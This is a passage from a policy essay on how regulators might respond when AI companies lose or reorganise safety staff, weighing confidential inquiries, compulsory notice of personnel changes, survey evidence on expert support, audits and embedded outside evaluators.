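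Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, took the opposite view and treated Twitter's staff cuts as a compliance matter. Asking takes little effort, so it makes sense even if two companies in three have a good answer. The best questions are about the work. Who now holds each of the departed person's duties, and since when? Which planned tests has the company delayed or dropped? Did the person put any concerns in writing, and who replied? An authority asking these questions would not need to decide whether OpenAI had "disbanded" its Preparedness team, because the company would have to account for the team's work, whatever it was now called. The questions would also help to expose a team that existed mostly in name, since it would have few duties to hand over.

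Staff privacy is a good reason to keep some answers confidential. People leave because of illness, family or a better offer, and the public has no claim to know which. Dismissals are harder to handle. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited sexual discrimination when it fired an executive in January 2026 who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. Explaining such a dismissal in public would spread an accusation about a named person, but if OpenAI told nobody, outsiders could not rule out retaliation. A confidential answer to a regulator would avoid the publicity and still let officials check for retaliation. Staffing figures may also need to be confidential when a team is very small. If xAI has only two or three safety staff, almost any breakdown would identify them.

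The case for compulsory notice is that an authority can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of. Expert support for such a requirement is untested. None of the 50 practices in the survey by Schuett and colleagues concerned notice of staff changes, nor did any of the 50 others that participants suggested. The nearest statements, on warning others before deploying a powerful model, were among the least popular. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated notifying a government before deployment 0.9 on average. The average was 0.5 among respondents from AI companies and 1.5 among academics, though with so few people the difference could be chance. Developers might show similarly weak support for giving notice of changes to their staff.

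On the other hand, 87% of those who answered agreed that companies should state publicly how they make high-stakes decisions about their models. Such a statement goes out of date when the people or their powers change, and a notice of the change would correct it. In the same survey, 79% wanted companies to have a chief risk officer, a post that a notice rule could cover.

A rule requiring notice of personnel changes works best where a company has named the post. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Meta has a Director of Alignment and Risk. Google DeepMind's framework identifies no single role as the decision-maker, according to the Future of Life Institute, so a law would first have to make the company name one. The rule should also cover a loss of powers, because a company could otherwise keep the officer in place and give the decisions to someone else without giving notice.

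Companies could object that a notice rule would discourage honest reorganisation. If every change brought an inquiry, a company might keep a bad arrangement, or leave an empty team on its chart to avoid reporting the closure. Boeing's changes before the expert panel arrived were mostly improvements, and a notice rule would have covered them too. An authority can reduce this problem by collecting notices of promotions and new powers as well as losses of staff or powers, and treating them all as routine, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when a reactor operator changes jobs. Companies would then want to report improvements, such as giving the head of safety a veto.

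An audit is much more expensive, and a single departure is too weak a reason to start one. In the invented example, auditing every company that lost its safety head would mean 240 audits of sound companies. Even with both signs, a third to a half of the audits would find nothing wrong. It would be more sensible to wait for evidence about the safeguards themselves, such as skipped tests or an unanswered warning like the ones two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives. Regular audits avoid the problem because they don't need a trigger. They also have more support. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, 86% of the respondents who rated outside governance audits said companies should commission them, and a similar share wanted an internal audit team that reports to the board.

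Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could make some of these audits unnecessary. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. These staff could see whether a new head of safety attends the meetings where the company decides on launches, which an organisation chart would not show. How much an authority learned from them would depend on what they were free to pass on. After a similar pilot at OpenAI, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.
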